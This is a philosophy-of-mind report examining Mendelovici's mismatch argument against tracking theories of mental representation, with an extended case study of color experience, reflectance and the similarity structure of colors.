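# Mismatch Arguments Against Tracking Theories of Mental Representation

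## What tracking theories claim and how the mismatch argument tests them

In the philosophy of mind, tracking theories of mental representation are attempts to explain why a mental state is about one thing and not another, for instance why a certain brain state is a thought about horses. According to these theories, the state is about whatever it tracks. Tracking means detecting something in the environment, carrying information about it, or having the function of corresponding to it. Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Jerry Fodor developed the best-known versions in the 1980s and 1990s. Mendelovici and Bourget, who reject tracking theories, described them in *Naturalizing intentionality* (2014) as arguably still the most popular accounts of mental representation.

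The mismatch argument is an objection to all of these theories. Angela Mendelovici has developed it most fully, above all in her book *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018). She argues that some ordinary mental states track one property and represent another. If she is right, tracking theories give the wrong account of what those states represent.

### Intentionality, content and phenomenal character

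A thought that grass is green is about grass and represents it as green. A visual experience of a cup represents a cup. Philosophers call this feature of mental states intentionality (the word has nothing to do with doing things on purpose), and they call what a state represents its content. A state can have content even if what it represents doesn't exist, as when someone believes that Pegasus has wings.

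Mendelovici and Bourget (2018), in *Consciousness and Intentionality*, define intentionality by pointing to examples of this kind. It is what we notice in ourselves when we think or see, and are tempted to describe with words like "about" and "of". They leave out beliefs that a person holds but is not currently thinking of, because nobody can observe those directly. Other philosophers, including Fodor, treat intentionality as something we posit to explain what people do. If intentionality is what introspection picks out, then introspection is an obvious source of evidence about a state's content, but it has less authority if intentionality is a posit. Bourget has tended to use a third definition in his own work. Stratman (2021), reviewing *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality*, worries that defining the term by introspected examples unfairly favors Mendelovici's conclusions. This worry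 seems strongest against her claim that unconscious beliefs have no genuine intentionality, and weaker against the mismatch argument, whose main cases are conscious thoughts and perceptions that both camps already count as intentional.

Conscious states also have phenomenal character, which is what it is like to be in them, such as what it is like to see a ripe tomato, have a headache, or feel déjà vu. For a long time many philosophers treated phenomenal character and intentionality as independent. Horgan and Tienson called this view separatism when they argued against it in 2002. On this view, pains and itches have a feel, beliefs have a content, and neither fact explains the other.

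Written words have content too, but on a common view they get it from the people who use them. Philosophers call this kind of content derived and all other content original. Tracking theories and their main rival in this report are both theories of original intentionality.

### Three ways of tracking

Part of the appeal of tracking theories is that they explain representation using only causes, correlations and evolutionary histories, none of which a natural scientist would object to. In a 1987 passage that Mendelovici and Bourget quote, Fodor expected physicists to finish their list of basic properties one day and did not expect aboutness to be on it. He concluded, "If aboutness is real, it must really be something else." The philosophy of language also encouraged tracking theories, because Hilary Putnam, Tyler Burge and Saul Kripke had persuaded many people that words refer to things through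 causal connections with them, which made it easy to take the same view of thoughts.

Dretske's 1981 theory explains mental content in terms of information and learning. For example, a child's concept HORSE (capitals mark the representation, not the animal) represents whatever causes it, or would cause it, while the child is learning when to apply it. The content is fixed after that, so a later misapplication is a mistake and does not change what the concept means. By 1988 Dretske had moved to a different account, on which a representation represents what it has the function of indicating. Some representations get this function from evolution and others from experience.

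Millikan's theory is the standard example of teleosemantics, the kind of tracking theory that fixes content by evolved functions. Karen Neander has developed another. Millikan looks at the system that uses a representation, which she calls its consumer, and at what that system did in the organism's ancestors that led natural selection to favor it. The content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer to do its job. For example, a beaver slaps the water with its tail when it senses danger, and other beavers hear the splash and dive. In their ancestors, diving at a splash was useful only when some danger was present, so the splash represents danger. It would do so even if most splashes were false alarms. The same account applies to states inside one animal's head, and it can give results that a causal theorist would not expect. Suppose that food triggered some state in our ancestors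 and that this helped them survive. As Mendelovici (2012) reads Millikan in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, the state may then represent a good source of nutrients, although being nutritious is not what triggers it.

Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence tries to explain representation by comparing causal connections, without appealing to evolutionary history. Cows cause the representation COW, but distant horses sometimes do too. If cows stopped causing COW, distant horses would also stop, since they cause it only by looking like cows. If distant horses stopped causing it, perhaps because the viewer started using binoculars, cows would still cause it. The horse connection depends on the cow connection but not vice versa, so on this theory COW represents cows.

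These theories can disagree about a single state because any state tracks many things. Mendelovici's example is a migrating bird that navigates by sensing magnetic fields. Some state in the bird tracks the field and, through it, a place such as Florida. Much of the argument among tracking theorists has been over which of these tracking relations gives a state its content.

The rival phenomenal intentionality theory holds that all original intentionality comes from phenomenal character. Someone who has an experience with a certain reddish character thereby represents red, whatever in the environment caused the experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes three versions. On the weak view, which even many opponents could accept, some intentional states consist in phenomenal states. On the moderate view, which most defenders hold, all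 other intentional states get their intentionality at least partly from these. On the strong view, all intentional states consist in phenomenal states. Mendelovici takes the strong view and also identifies a state's content with its phenomenal character. The entry notes that the phenomenal intentionality theory is strictly compatible with tracking theories, since phenomenal character might itself consist in tracking. Anyone who combines them would also face the mismatch argument, because they would have to explain how a state that tracks one property comes to have the phenomenal character that goes with another.

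### Superficial character and deep nature

Mendelovici explains how introspection could refute a tracking theory, even though nobody can tell by introspection whether they bear a causal relation to cows, by separating a content's superficial character from its deep nature. The superficial character is the set of features that make the content recognizable as the content it is, roughly how it strikes the person who has the thought. The deep nature is what the content is metaphysically, which might be a property in the world, a set of possible worlds (complete ways that things could have been), or an aspect of the thinker's own state. You can be quite sure that you are thinking about grass and not snow, and that greenness is part of what you are thinking, without having any opinion on which of those is correct.

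Woodward observes in *Primer, proposal, and paradigm*, a review essay on the book, that no direct conceptual link joins deep nature to superficial character. A theory of deep nature can still be wrong about superficial character because the details of each theory connect the two. Tracking theorists claim that contents are tracked properties, and they also supply a rule that picks out a particular property, with its own features, for each state. For HORSE, the rule picks out the property of being a horse. A content consisting of that property ought to strike the thinker as having to do with horses, and it does. For the experience of a tomato's color, most versions of the rule pick out surface reflectance, the proportion of light that a surface reflects at each wavelength. A content consisting of that property ought to have something to do with light or wavelengths, either in how it strikes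 us or in what we can go on to do with it. The phenomenal intentionality theorist's rule gives a different result for the same experience, a content as simple as the color looks.

I think this step, from the chosen property to how the content should strike us, is less secure than the rest. A tracking theorist can accept the distinction and use it in reply. Perhaps the deep nature of the content is a reflectance, and a reflectance is the sort of thing that strikes us as plain red when vision represents it. I return to this reply below because it amounts to denying one of the argument's premises.

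Mendelovici uses two sources of evidence about a state's superficial character, introspection and psychological role, which she takes to be independent of any theory of intentionality. A state's psychological role is its effects on inference, behavior and further thought. If a state represented wavelengths, one would expect its owner to be able to conclude something about wavelengths from it. But as Mendelovici and Bourget point out in *Naturalizing intentionality*, nobody can infer from seeing an exact shade of blue that the surface has any of the complicated properties the experience could be said to track, and people do not treat blue objects as if they took them to have such properties. Because neither test assumes a view about what gives a state its content, a follower of Fodor and a follower of Mendelovici could agree on the observations and still disagree about whether the observations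 bear on content.

Treating psychological role as evidence of content is different from holding that content consists in psychological role. Functional role theorists hold something like the latter view, which Mendelovici also rejects. She argues that the causal relations among a person's inner states do not determine what any of those states is about.

### The argument, step by step

Let R be a mental state, T the property it tracks, and E the property that the evidence favors.

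1. The tracking theory assigns R the content T, because T is what R tracks.
2. Introspection and psychological role show that R has the content E.
3. T and E are different properties.
4. So the tracking theory is wrong about R.

The book's second chapter covers method and its third covers the mismatch problem, and the reviewers' accounts of them fit these steps. In Stratman's summary of the color case, the theory predicts that color experience represents surface reflectance, but introspection reveals a simple quality that is neither a disposition nor a relation, which Mendelovici calls "edenic" after David Chalmers. These differ, so the prediction fails. Mendelovici thinks the prediction also fails for hotness, sweetness and moral properties.

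One mismatch is enough for the argument to succeed, because the theory it targets is meant to cover all original intentionality. Tracking may still give the right content in other cases. It does for HORSE, and Pautz, reviewing *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality*, notes that Mendelovici allows the tracking account some plausibility for the experience of a round shape. But Mendelovici also thinks that tracking relations cannot make a state represent anything at all, and that the mismatches are symptoms of this. Woodward and Stratman both report this as a separate claim, which seems correct, because a mismatch is evidence that content is not tracking but does not explain why.

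Tracking theorists can resist at each step.

Tracking theorists can reject step 1 and say that R tracks something other than T, since a state tracks many things. For color, the candidates include a disposition to reflect certain light, a disposition to cause certain experiences in us, and whatever physical structure underlies those dispositions. Mendelovici and Bourget reply that all the candidates are complicated in some way that the color we see is not, so the mismatch returns with a new T. To escape it this way, a tracking theorist would need to show that objects really have colors as simple as they look and that our visual systems detect them. Some tracking theorists may, more modestly, narrow the theory and hold that only simple representations get their content from tracking, and that complex representations are built out of simple ones. The critic's argument then works against them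 only if R is a simple representation.

Rejecting step 2 means denying that the evidence shows what R's content is. Fodor appealed to modes of presentation, the different ways one thing can appear to a thinker, as when someone thinks of Venus as the evening star and as the morning star without knowing they are the same planet. The state might then represent T under a mode of presentation that makes T seem like E. Michael Tye has suggested, for some perceptual cases, that we represent the tracked property without having a concept of it, which could be why we fail to recognize it. Mendelovici and Bourget are unconvinced by both. If the mode of presentation accounts for everything we would ordinarily call content, the tracked property has nothing left to explain. And lacking a concept of reflectance does not obviously make an unfamiliar property seem familiar. A more radical way to reject step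 2 is to say that findings in cognitive science settle what a state represents, whatever introspection suggests.

The remaining premise, step 3, rests on Leibniz's law. If T and E are the same property, whatever is true of T is true of E, so the critic looks for a feature that only one of them has. The tracking theorist can answer that the difference is only apparent. Pautz cites Alex Byrne and David Hilbert for the view that the red we see is a reflectance, although we cannot tell this by introspection. Mendelovici calls this identity poorly motivated. In *Consciousness and Intentionality* she and Bourget add that one can always rescue a theory by calling inconvenient differences illusory, so the claim needs independent support. Pautz thinks she dismisses the identity too quickly. If the round look of the tomato is a real property that we represent by tracking it, the simplest hypothesis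 may be that its red look is too. Pautz agrees that tracking theories fail, but he suspects that showing this will take more empirical arguments.

Lastly, one could concede the mismatch and keep the theory for its other merits, chiefly that it explains intentionality in scientifically respectable terms. Mendelovici and Bourget do not think such merits can make up for wrong predictions, and it is hard to see how they could if the theory is wrong about something as common as seeing colors.

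### A horse taken for a cow

The mismatch argument is related to older objections to tracking theories, some of which use imaginary cases. In one, a molecule-for-molecule copy of you assembles by chance in a swamp. The copy has no evolutionary history, so on Millikan's theory it has no thoughts, which many find absurd. Millikan accepts this consequence. Since there are no swamp-people, it is a less serious problem for her theory than a mismatch in color experience, which would make the theory wrong about everyone with color vision.

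The disjunction problem is closer to the mismatch argument, and the two are easy to confuse because both concern misrepresentation. In Fodor's example, someone takes an overweight horse in the distance for a cow. According to what Fodor called the crude causal theory, which nobody holds, a representation represents whatever causes it. The horse caused COW, so COW has the disjunctive content "cow or distant horse", and the person made no mistake in applying it to the horse. The problem also affects theories that people do hold. Against Dretske's 1981 account, Fodor pointed out that misleading animals can turn up during the learning period as well as after it.

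Tracking theorists respond by distinguishing the occasions that fix a representation's content from those that do not. For Millikan, the content-fixing occasions are the ones on which using the representation helped our ancestors, and for Fodor they are the ones that involve the stronger causal connection. If the distinction is drawn correctly, occasions involving cows fix the content and those involving distant horses do not, so a person who takes a distant horse for a cow has made a mistake.

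Drawing such a line does not help with a mismatch. The disjunction problem arises because COW has too many causes, but the right one is among them, so the theorist only has to exclude the others. If Mendelovici is right about color, the simple quality that an experience of red represents is not among its causes at all. However the occasions of seeing red are sorted, the cause on each would be some physical property of the surface. The tracking theorist would therefore have to allow for error on nearly every occasion, which Mendelovici calls reliable misrepresentation, and not only for occasional mistakes such as taking a distant horse for a cow.

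Fodor's theory may look like an exception, because it allows a representation to depend on a property that nothing has ever had, provided that a law connects the two. Mendelovici and Bourget reply that the law would have to be fairly strong, and that no plausible law of that kind connects our experiences with simple, uninstantiated colors. In 1990 Fodor also proposed that the property must actually have caused some instances of the representation, in which case a property that nothing has ever had could not be the content.

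## Red: the color seen and the reflectance tracked

If Mendelovici is right about color, people misrepresent the things around them almost every time they look at them. When someone with normal color vision looks at a ripe tomato in good light, it looks red and round. Tracking theorists and Mendelovici agree that this experience represents the tomato as having a certain color, and they agree about the physics and physiology behind it, but they disagree about which property the experience attributes to the tomato.

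### From the tomato to the eye

When light falls on the tomato, the skin absorbs some of it and reflects the rest. The proportion it reflects at each wavelength is its surface reflectance. A reflectance is a disposition, so the tomato keeps it even in a closed refrigerator, where there is no light to reflect. The light that reaches the eye depends on both the reflectance and the light source. In the retina, this light stimulates three types of cone cell, each sensitive to a broad band of wavelengths, and the visual system detects colors using only the responses of these cells.

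Byrne and Hilbert (2003), in *Color realism and color science*, explain why reflectance is a good candidate for what color vision tracks. A tomato does not seem to change color when someone carries it from a sunny garden into a kitchen with incandescent bulbs, although the light it sends to the eye changes a good deal. If color vision is usually right, it must be detecting something in the surface that stays the same when the lighting changes. Reflectance does stay the same, and vision scientists have proposed ways to recover it from the cone responses, usually with the help of light from the whole scene. It is less certain how well human vision does this, and Funt (2003), in *Imprecise Color Constancy versus Color Realism*, doubts that it can determine a surface's type of reflectance accurately enough for Byrne and Hilbert's purposes.

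Surfaces with different reflectances can produce the same cone response under one light and different responses under another. Suppose an eye has a single type of receptor, equally sensitive to two wavelengths and blind to all others. Surface A reflects 20 percent of the light at the first wavelength and 60 percent at the second, while surface B reflects 60 percent and 20 percent. Under a lamp that gives one unit of light at each wavelength, both surfaces send the receptor 0.8 units, and the eye cannot tell them apart. Under a lamp that gives two units at the first wavelength and one at the second, A sends 1.0 units and B sends 1.4, so the eye can distinguish them.

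Philosophers and color scientists call surfaces like A and B, which have different reflectances but look the same in a given light, metamers. Human eyes have three types of cone, which makes matches rarer, but the cones still reduce a whole reflectance curve to three numbers. Byrne and Hilbert plot four reflectance curves with very different shapes that would match for a standard human observer under one lamp. Metamers are probably rare among natural objects, but modern color technology produces many near matches, so a ripe tomato and a plastic copy can look alike while reflecting light quite differently.

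### What Tye, Dretske and Neander predict

Michael Tye holds that red is a reflectance, and that an experience of a red tomato represents the tomato as having that reflectance. Dretske holds that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that color vision has the function of indicating some objective feature of surfaces. According to Weger's *Is Representationalism Committed to Colour Physicalism?* (2022), Dretske does not say that this feature simply is a reflectance, although he gives reflectance a large part in specifying it. In discussing metamers, Dretske appeals to natural selection, arguing that human color vision evolved in particular circumstances because it helped people identify the colors of objects in those circumstances.

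Tye and Dretske also use representation to explain consciousness, holding that the phenomenal character of an experience is nothing more than content of a certain kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) illustrates the view with two people, one who sees a tomato and one who hallucinates a tomato that looks just the same. Both represent the redness of a tomato in the world, but in the second case the tomato does not exist. The reddish look is therefore a property that the experience attributes to a tomato. If that property is a reflectance, then the look is that reflectance, so Tye and Dretske cannot concede that the two differ.

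Woodward, in *Primer, proposal, and paradigm*, sees a tension between two reasons for holding the view. One is that when people looking at a tomato try to attend to their experience of red, they end up attending to the red of the tomato. The other is the hope of explaining consciousness in terms of tracking. But people find a simple quality when they attend to the tomato, while their visual system tracks a reflectance.

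Karen Neander's theory gives the most explicit derivation of the claim that color perception represents reflectance. *Kolors Without Colors, Representation Without Intentionality* (Mendelovici and Bourget 2020) sets out the version in her 2017 book *A Mark of the Mental*, on which a perceptual state represents whatever its producing system has the function of responding to. More than one thing can meet this condition, since color vision responds to the light from the tomato and, through that light, to the tomato's skin. Neander therefore adds that the state represents the most distant candidate, which for color is a surface reflectance. She calls this property a "kolor" because she allows that the word "red" and the concept of red may stand for something else, though she accepts that the perception itself represents a kolor.

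This derivation has trouble with colors our ancestors never encountered. Mendelovici and Bourget suggest some neon colors as examples. If no ancestor ever saw the shade of a neon-red plastic tomato, natural selection cannot have given color vision the function of responding to that shade, and the theory assigns no content to the experience of it. Neander has a second rule that can cover new cases, but it applies only where representations resemble one another in the same pattern as the things they represent, and she grants that similarities among colors do not match similarities among reflectances in this way. She dismisses a similar example, Hume's never-before-seen shade of blue, as too far-fetched to matter, but neon plastic is a much more realistic case.

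### The red that seems to be on the tomato

David Chalmers (2006), in *Perception and the Fall from Eden*, introduces the rival property with a story. In the Garden of Eden, people were directly acquainted with objects and their properties, without a causal chain from object to brain. When an apple looked red, it was "gloriously, perfectly, and primitively red". Edenic red, also called primitive red, is the simple quality that Mendelovici finds in our own experience of color. She holds that no apple or tomato has ever had it, even though our experiences represent tomatoes as having it.

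Mendelovici and Bourget claim that a person looking at a tomato can tell by introspection that the experience represents a reddish quality, something like edenic red, and not a disposition to reflect certain proportions of light. They compare this to the way anyone can tell that they are thinking of a beach and not of a volcano.

Their other evidence is the experience's psychological role. Someone who sees the tomato will probably come to believe that there is a red tomato in front of them, and may pick it up and slice it, but forms no beliefs about kolors. What people say about colors supports the same conclusion. Untrained observers don't mention wavelengths, but Byrne and Hilbert report that people readily describe a colored chip as having some yellow in it, or less red than another chip, and that different people give similar answers when asked for percentages.

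People expect a tomato to be the same color in the kitchen as it was in the garden. This expectation doesn't show whether they represent a reflectance or a primitive red, since either would be a lasting feature of the tomato's surface. The evidence for primitive red over reflectance is mostly that people notice, infer and say nothing about light when they see something red. The only positive evidence is that they do notice a reddish quality. How much this evidence proves depends on whether people would notice a reflectance if they were representing one.

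### Other properties the experience might track

The tomato's exact reflectance is the easiest candidate to rule out, and doing so does not require introspection. A metameric copy of the tomato has a different reflectance, yet no observer can tell the two apart in the relevant light. Byrne and Hilbert accept this and identify each color, including each exact shade, with a type of reflectance, a large set whose members can differ greatly. In a simplified version of their account, an object is reddish if, under light with equal energy at every wavelength, it would reflect light that stimulates the long-wavelength cones more than the middle-wavelength ones.

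Weger objects that the only thing uniting the members of such a set is that they look the same to us, so a theory meant to define colors without mentioning human responses relies on them after all. Byrne and Hilbert concede that the sets are of no interest to physicists but reply that membership is still objective, since rubies would have had the relevant type of reflectance even if humans had never evolved. Both points seem right. Whether the tomato belongs to the set does not depend on anyone, but our only reason to pick out that set from the infinitely many others that contain the tomato comes from human vision.

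Replacing exact reflectances with reflectance types doesn't remove the qualitative mismatch and probably makes it worse. Whether something is red now depends partly on which lamp we choose as the reference. In the two-wavelength example, A and B belong to one type if we sort them under the first lamp and to different types if we sort them under the second. Nobody who looks at a tomato sees it as one of a family of surfaces that have different reflectances but match under a reference light.

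Red light sources are a further complication, because a stoplight can match a tomato in color although the stoplight's reflectance has little to do with how it looks. Byrne and Hilbert therefore replace reflectance with productance, the disposition of a surface to reflect, emit or transmit light in a certain proportion to the light that falls on it. If a surface reflects a fraction r of the light at some wavelength and also emits an amount e, then under a lamp of intensity i its productance at that wavelength is (ri + e)/i. For a surface that reflects half the light and emits 10 units, productance is 1.5 when the lamp gives 10 units and 0.6 when it gives 100. A light source therefore has a separate productance for each lamp that illuminates it. Byrne and Hilbert (2003), in *Color realism redux*, call this view productance physicalism.

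In the dissertation *Color experience*, Jakab (2001) doubts that red things have anything physical in common. They include reflecting surfaces, transparent volumes, light sources, and fluorescent and phosphorescent objects, yet they all appear to share one striking property. A tracking theorist who agreed could still say that experience represents a disjunction, roughly "reflects light in this way or emits it in that way or transmits it in this other way". But an experience of a tomato doesn't present a list of alternatives, or a formula that mentions a light source.

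Identifying red with a disposition to cause experiences unifies the cases better. On this proposal, something is red if it is disposed to produce reddish experiences in normal observers under standard conditions, which is true of the tomato, its plastic copy and the stoplight alike. Tye and Dretske cannot accept this, however, because they explain the reddish character of an experience by saying that the experience represents red. It would be circular for them to then explain red as the power to produce experiences with that character. Byrne and Hilbert object that square things are disposed to look square, yet nobody concludes that being square consists in that disposition. A defender of the proposal therefore needs to explain why the nature of color involves viewers when the nature of shape does not.

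A tracking theorist can avoid the circularity by giving some other account of phenomenal character. The mismatch remains, because the disposition involves observers and the red appears to belong to the tomato independently of them. Of all the candidates, the disposition differs most plainly from the color as it appears.

Color primitivists would remove the mismatch by holding that tomatoes really are red in the simple way they appear to be. Weger presses the standard objection that light, surfaces and nervous systems already explain our color experiences, which leaves primitive colors with no causal role. This objection is particularly awkward for tracking theorists. A visual system cannot respond to a property that has no effects, so Neander could not appeal to primitive red. A theory based on information might do better, because if primitive red always accompanied a certain type of reflectance,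 a state that carried information about one would carry information about the other. But then the theory would give no reason to think that the experience represents the primitive color rather than the reflectance.

### Red as a reflectance that does not look like one

Byrne and Hilbert reply that the mismatch may be only apparent. They distinguish phenomenal color, the property that a tomato appears to have, from physical color, the optical property responsible for its appearance, but point out that the two may turn out to be the same property. At the start of chemistry it made sense to treat salt and sodium chloride as two topics, although they are one substance. Similarly, no one can tell by looking at a glass of water that it contains hydrogen, but nobody concludes from this that the liquid isn't H2O. If red is a type of reflectance in the way that water is H2O, then we should expect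 people who see red to be unable to infer anything about wavelengths, and the third premise of the mismatch argument, that the tracked and represented properties differ, is false.

They present this as a credible hypothesis and do not claim to prove it. Reflectance is already part of the causal explanation of color experience. The usual arguments that nothing is colored, or that objects have primitive colors, both depend on first showing that colors could not be physical properties, so neither succeeds if colors could still be reflectances.

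Mendelovici replies that the identity is poorly motivated, and a comparison with water suggests why one might think so. People recognize water by features such as being liquid at room temperature and dissolving salt, and chemists accept that water is H2O largely because being H2O explains those features. People recognize red only by its reddish look. Reflectance explains why a certain mixture of light reaches the eye, but not why that mixture should look reddish rather than bluish, which seems to depend on the observer's nervous system. Byrne and Hilbert would say that this confuses properties of the experience with properties that the experience represents. The tomato is red, not the experience, and explaining why an experience of a certain kind occurs is separate from saying what color the tomato has. That distinction is fair, but Tye and Dretske cannot use it to set the reddish look aside,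 because on their theory the look is itself a represented property.

A tracking theorist could use the tracking theory itself to argue that red is a type of reflectance. If a state represents whatever covaries with it in the right way, and a type of reflectance covaries with experiences of red in that way, then red is that type of reflectance. Byrne and Hilbert describe this argument but don't adopt it, because they find none of the existing naturalistic theories of content convincing. It would also beg the question against Mendelovici, who disputes that tracking fixes content. The best-known defense of the view that red is a type of reflectance therefore doesn't support tracking theories.

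Byrne and Hilbert rely on the assumption that people often see colors correctly. Mendelovici rejects it, but her view doesn't make color vision useless, since a color experience that is wrong in the same way every time could still lead someone to ripe fruit. Byrne and Hilbert also have to qualify the assumption. In a 1968 study that they cite, fifty people with normal color vision chose the light that looked green to them with no trace of blue or yellow, and their choices ranged from 490 to 520 nanometers. Light 15 nanometers from a person's own pure green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to that person. If a surface has only one exact shade, then many people see that shade slightly wrong. Byrne and Hilbert accept this and maintain that people still typically see green things as green. Their assumption therefore covers broad colors, like the red of a tomato, but not exact shades.

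### The round shape of the same tomato

Pautz thought the charge of poor motivation was too strong because a person plausibly represents the tomato's round shape by tracking it. The color and the shape appear on the same surface in the same experience, so a single account of both would be simpler than two.

The strength of this argument depends on how alike color and shape are, and Jakab describes several differences. The ancient Greeks worked out what shapes are by looking at things and thinking about them. Nobody could have discovered reflectance that way, and people learned the optical basis of color only through empirical science. The visual system also passes on far more detail about shape than about color. A person who sees that a tomato is round can work out that it will roll, has no corners, and would show a roughly circular face if cut through the middle, and can check all of this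 by hand or with a ruler. Byrne and Hilbert acknowledge that there are independent tests of whether someone is seeing a shape correctly but none for color, partly because no other sense detects color.

These differences matter because they appear in the same evidence that Mendelovici uses. The inferences people can draw from seeing the tomato's shape fit its actual shape, but the inferences they can draw from seeing its color have nothing to do with reflectance. A uniform hypothesis is simpler, but that is a weaker reason to accept it when the two cases differ in this way.

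Jakab's contrast may show only that color vision is cruder than shape vision. A dashboard warning lamp indicates that the fuel is low without giving the driver any idea of how many liters remain or what fuel is made of, and color vision may represent reflectance in the same limited way. This would explain why people can infer so little about reflectance from the colors they see, but it does not account for the reddish quality. Someone who looks at a tomato takes the red to be a feature of the tomato, whereas the driver does not take the orange of the lamp to be a feature of the fuel.

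### Reflectance under a mode of presentation

Jakab points out that seeing a circular object is very different from feeling the same one, so one property, such as shape, can appear in more than one way. A tracking theorist can apply this to red and say that the experience represents a reflectance under a mode of presentation that makes the reflectance appear reddish.

Whether this helps depends on what the mode of presentation contributes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its discussion of perception, credits Chalmers with a relevant distinction between Russellian and Fregean content. Russellian content consists only of the objects and properties themselves, while Fregean content includes the mode of presentation.

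Suppose first that the reddish mode of presentation is part of the content, as in the example of Venus. Someone who thinks of Venus as the evening star thinks of it as having a further property, shining in the evening sky, which it really has. If the reddish mode works the same way, it attributes a further property to the tomato, and the tracking theorist has to explain how the experience comes to represent that property. If the experience does so by tracking a reflectance, the original question comes up again about the mode. If it tracks nothing, some original content does not come from tracking.

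Suppose instead that the mode has no content and is only a difference in how the brain handles the information, as when the same word appears in two typefaces. Jakab's position is close to this. He thinks that we represent the colors of objects, that these colors are physical properties, and that what it is like to see them depends on how our visual systems work. Tye and Dretske cannot accept a mode without content, because they identify the phenomenal character of an experience with its content. Other tracking theorists can, but they then have to explain why the reddish quality seems to be on the tomato if the experience does not represent it. The view is also difficult for Byrne and Hilbert, because they count something as part of an experience's content if and only if it visually appears to the subject to be so.

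For one part of the mismatch, though, a mode of presentation does not need content of its own. Boccardi (2013), in *Are Colors Real?*, argues that colors are relations between surfaces and retinas, and that vision presents them as though they belonged to the tomato alone. In his view, this shows only that we must be able to describe a color as a property of a single object, not that its nature involves nothing else. Similarly, "It is noon" is true only relative to a time zone, but a child who has never heard of time zones can say it and be right. The child leaves out the time zone without denying that there is one. An experience might likewise leave out the relation between the tomato and the light, or the tomato and the eye, without representing a color that lacks such relations.

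### How much introspection can establish about red

Boccardi's point suggests dividing the claim that experience represents a primitive color into two parts. The negative part is that the red is not a relation, a disposition or a complex. The positive part is that there is a reddish quality that the tomato appears to have.

Introspection gives weak support to the negative part. To support the claim that red is primitive, a person would have to notice that the red of a tomato has no complexity, not merely fail to notice any. A person who fails to notice that a property is relational may still be aware of that property without being aware of everything about it, as the water and time-zone examples suggest.

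Introspective reports also conflict on simpler matters, such as how many qualities an experience presents. Looking at a white page, Mendelovici finds a single whiteness that is both what the experience represents and its phenomenal character. Woodward, looking up at a corner of his office where two white walls meet a white ceiling, reports many gradients of white and gray, and also one uniform white that all three surfaces appear to share. He concludes that there are two kinds of whiteness, one belonging to the experience and one that it represents. The same question arises for the tomato, whose shaded side looks darker than the side facing the window even though the whole tomato looks the same red. If careful people disagree about how many qualities they find, it is hard to trust introspection about whether one of those qualities is relational.

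The positive part is much better supported. The experience attributes a quality to the tomato that people can recognize and compare with others, and a description of the tomato's reflectance does not convey it. Introspection therefore rules out the idea that vision represents a reflectance in terms of light and wavelengths. It does not rule out that the quality is a reflectance, just as tasting salt does not rule out that salt is sodium chloride. Tracking theorists still need a reason to accept that the quality and the reflectance are identical. Reflectance's place in the causal chain and the parallel with shape give some reason, but neither accounts for the reddish quality. The tomato case counts against tracking theories without refuting them. Similarity provides a firmer test, because people can say that red is more like violet than like yellow without taking a view on whether red is primitive.

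## Similar colors, smells and pains: when the order of experience differs from the order of stimuli

Colors resemble one another in a definite pattern. Red is more like violet than like yellow, and orange is more like red than like green. Smells, tastes and pains are ordered too. A lemon smells more like a lime than like chocolate, and one pain can be twice as bad as another. If an experience represents the physical property it tracks, the tracked properties should resemble one another in the same pattern as the experienced qualities. A structural mismatch is a case where the two patterns differ.

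In 1988, the philosopher C. L. Hardin set out the evidence that the order of color experiences differs from the order of the stimuli. In *Sensory Awareness Is not a Wide Physical Relation* (2006), Pautz used the science of color, pain and taste to argue that no relation of the kind Tye, Dretske, Fodor or Millikan describe could explain what perceptual experiences represent.

### Three lights and three paints

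Light with a wavelength of about 430 nanometers looks violet, light of about 580 looks yellow, and light of about 650 looks red. The yellow wavelength lies between the other two, so it is closer to each of them than they are to each other. To people with normal color vision, however, violet and red look more like each other than either looks like yellow. Wavelengths form a line with violet and red near opposite ends, but the colors people see form something like a circle.

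Suppose a tracking theorist says that people who see these lights represent their wavelengths. Violet would then be a wavelength of about 430 nanometers and red one of about 650, so violet would resemble yellow more than it resembles red. It doesn't, so the colors people represent are not wavelengths. Like the argument about the reddish look of a tomato, this one relies on Leibniz's law, but here the feature that only one of the two properties has is a relation to other colors.

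A tracking theorist can't easily treat this relation as an accident. Jakab points out that if a purple surface changed so that it looked more like green things than like red things, it would no longer look purple. He also describes a second kind of order among colors, the division between binary and unitary ones. Orange is binary because it looks both reddish and yellowish, while a pure yellow is unitary because it looks neither reddish nor greenish. To most people, light of 577 nanometers looks pure yellow, or close to it, and light of 590 nanometers looks orange, yet neither light is a mixture of other lights.

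The same difficulty arises if color experiences represent reflectances, which is more plausible than that they represent single wavelengths. Suppose a violet paint reflects 60 percent of short-wavelength light, 10 percent of middle-wavelength light and 20 percent of long-wavelength light. A red paint reflects 10, 10 and 60 percent, and a yellow paint reflects 10, 60 and 60 percent. The differences across the three bands add up to 50 points between red and yellow and 90 between red and violet. By this measure red is more like yellow, but it looks more like violet.

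The size of the mismatch depends on the paints and on the measure. In this example the violet paint is still closer to red (90 points) than to yellow (140 points), which matches how it looks. Mendelovici and Bourget, following Hardin, make the stronger claim that the reflectances of a certain violet and a certain red are both closer to that of a yellow than they are to each other. A reflectance curve has a value at every wavelength, and there is no single physically correct way to compare two whole curves. Tracking theorists therefore have some freedom to choose the respects in which colors resemble one another, and Byrne and Hilbert use this freedom in their reply.

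### Neander's two routes to a content

In Neander's theory, a perceptual state can get its content in either of two ways, one of which depends on similarity. The simpler way is through a function to respond to something, which led her to reflectance as the content in the tomato case. The other is through a function to produce analogs, states that resemble and differ from one another in the same pattern as some family of things in the world. Each state then represents the thing in the corresponding place in the pattern.

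Suppose an animal has a range of inner states for distance, and its states for two and three meters are more alike than either is like its state for twenty. If the system evolved so that similarities among its states match similarities among distances, the animal can represent a distance none of its ancestors encountered, because the whole pattern determines what each state represents. A function to respond to particular distances would not explain how the animal could do this.

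Neander uses the analog route wherever it applies and the response route elsewhere. Her rule that a state represents the most distant candidate holds on both routes. Color states get their contents only from the response route, because the similarities among them don't mirror those among reflectances.

This raises several problems. One is the neon-red plastic tomato, which Mendelovici and Bourget think may have counterparts among some everyday shades. Another is that color states seem to be a model case of analog representation. On the standard account of color processing, the brain states for red and violet share a component that the state for yellow lacks, and it is natural to think that this reflects a similarity between red and violet.

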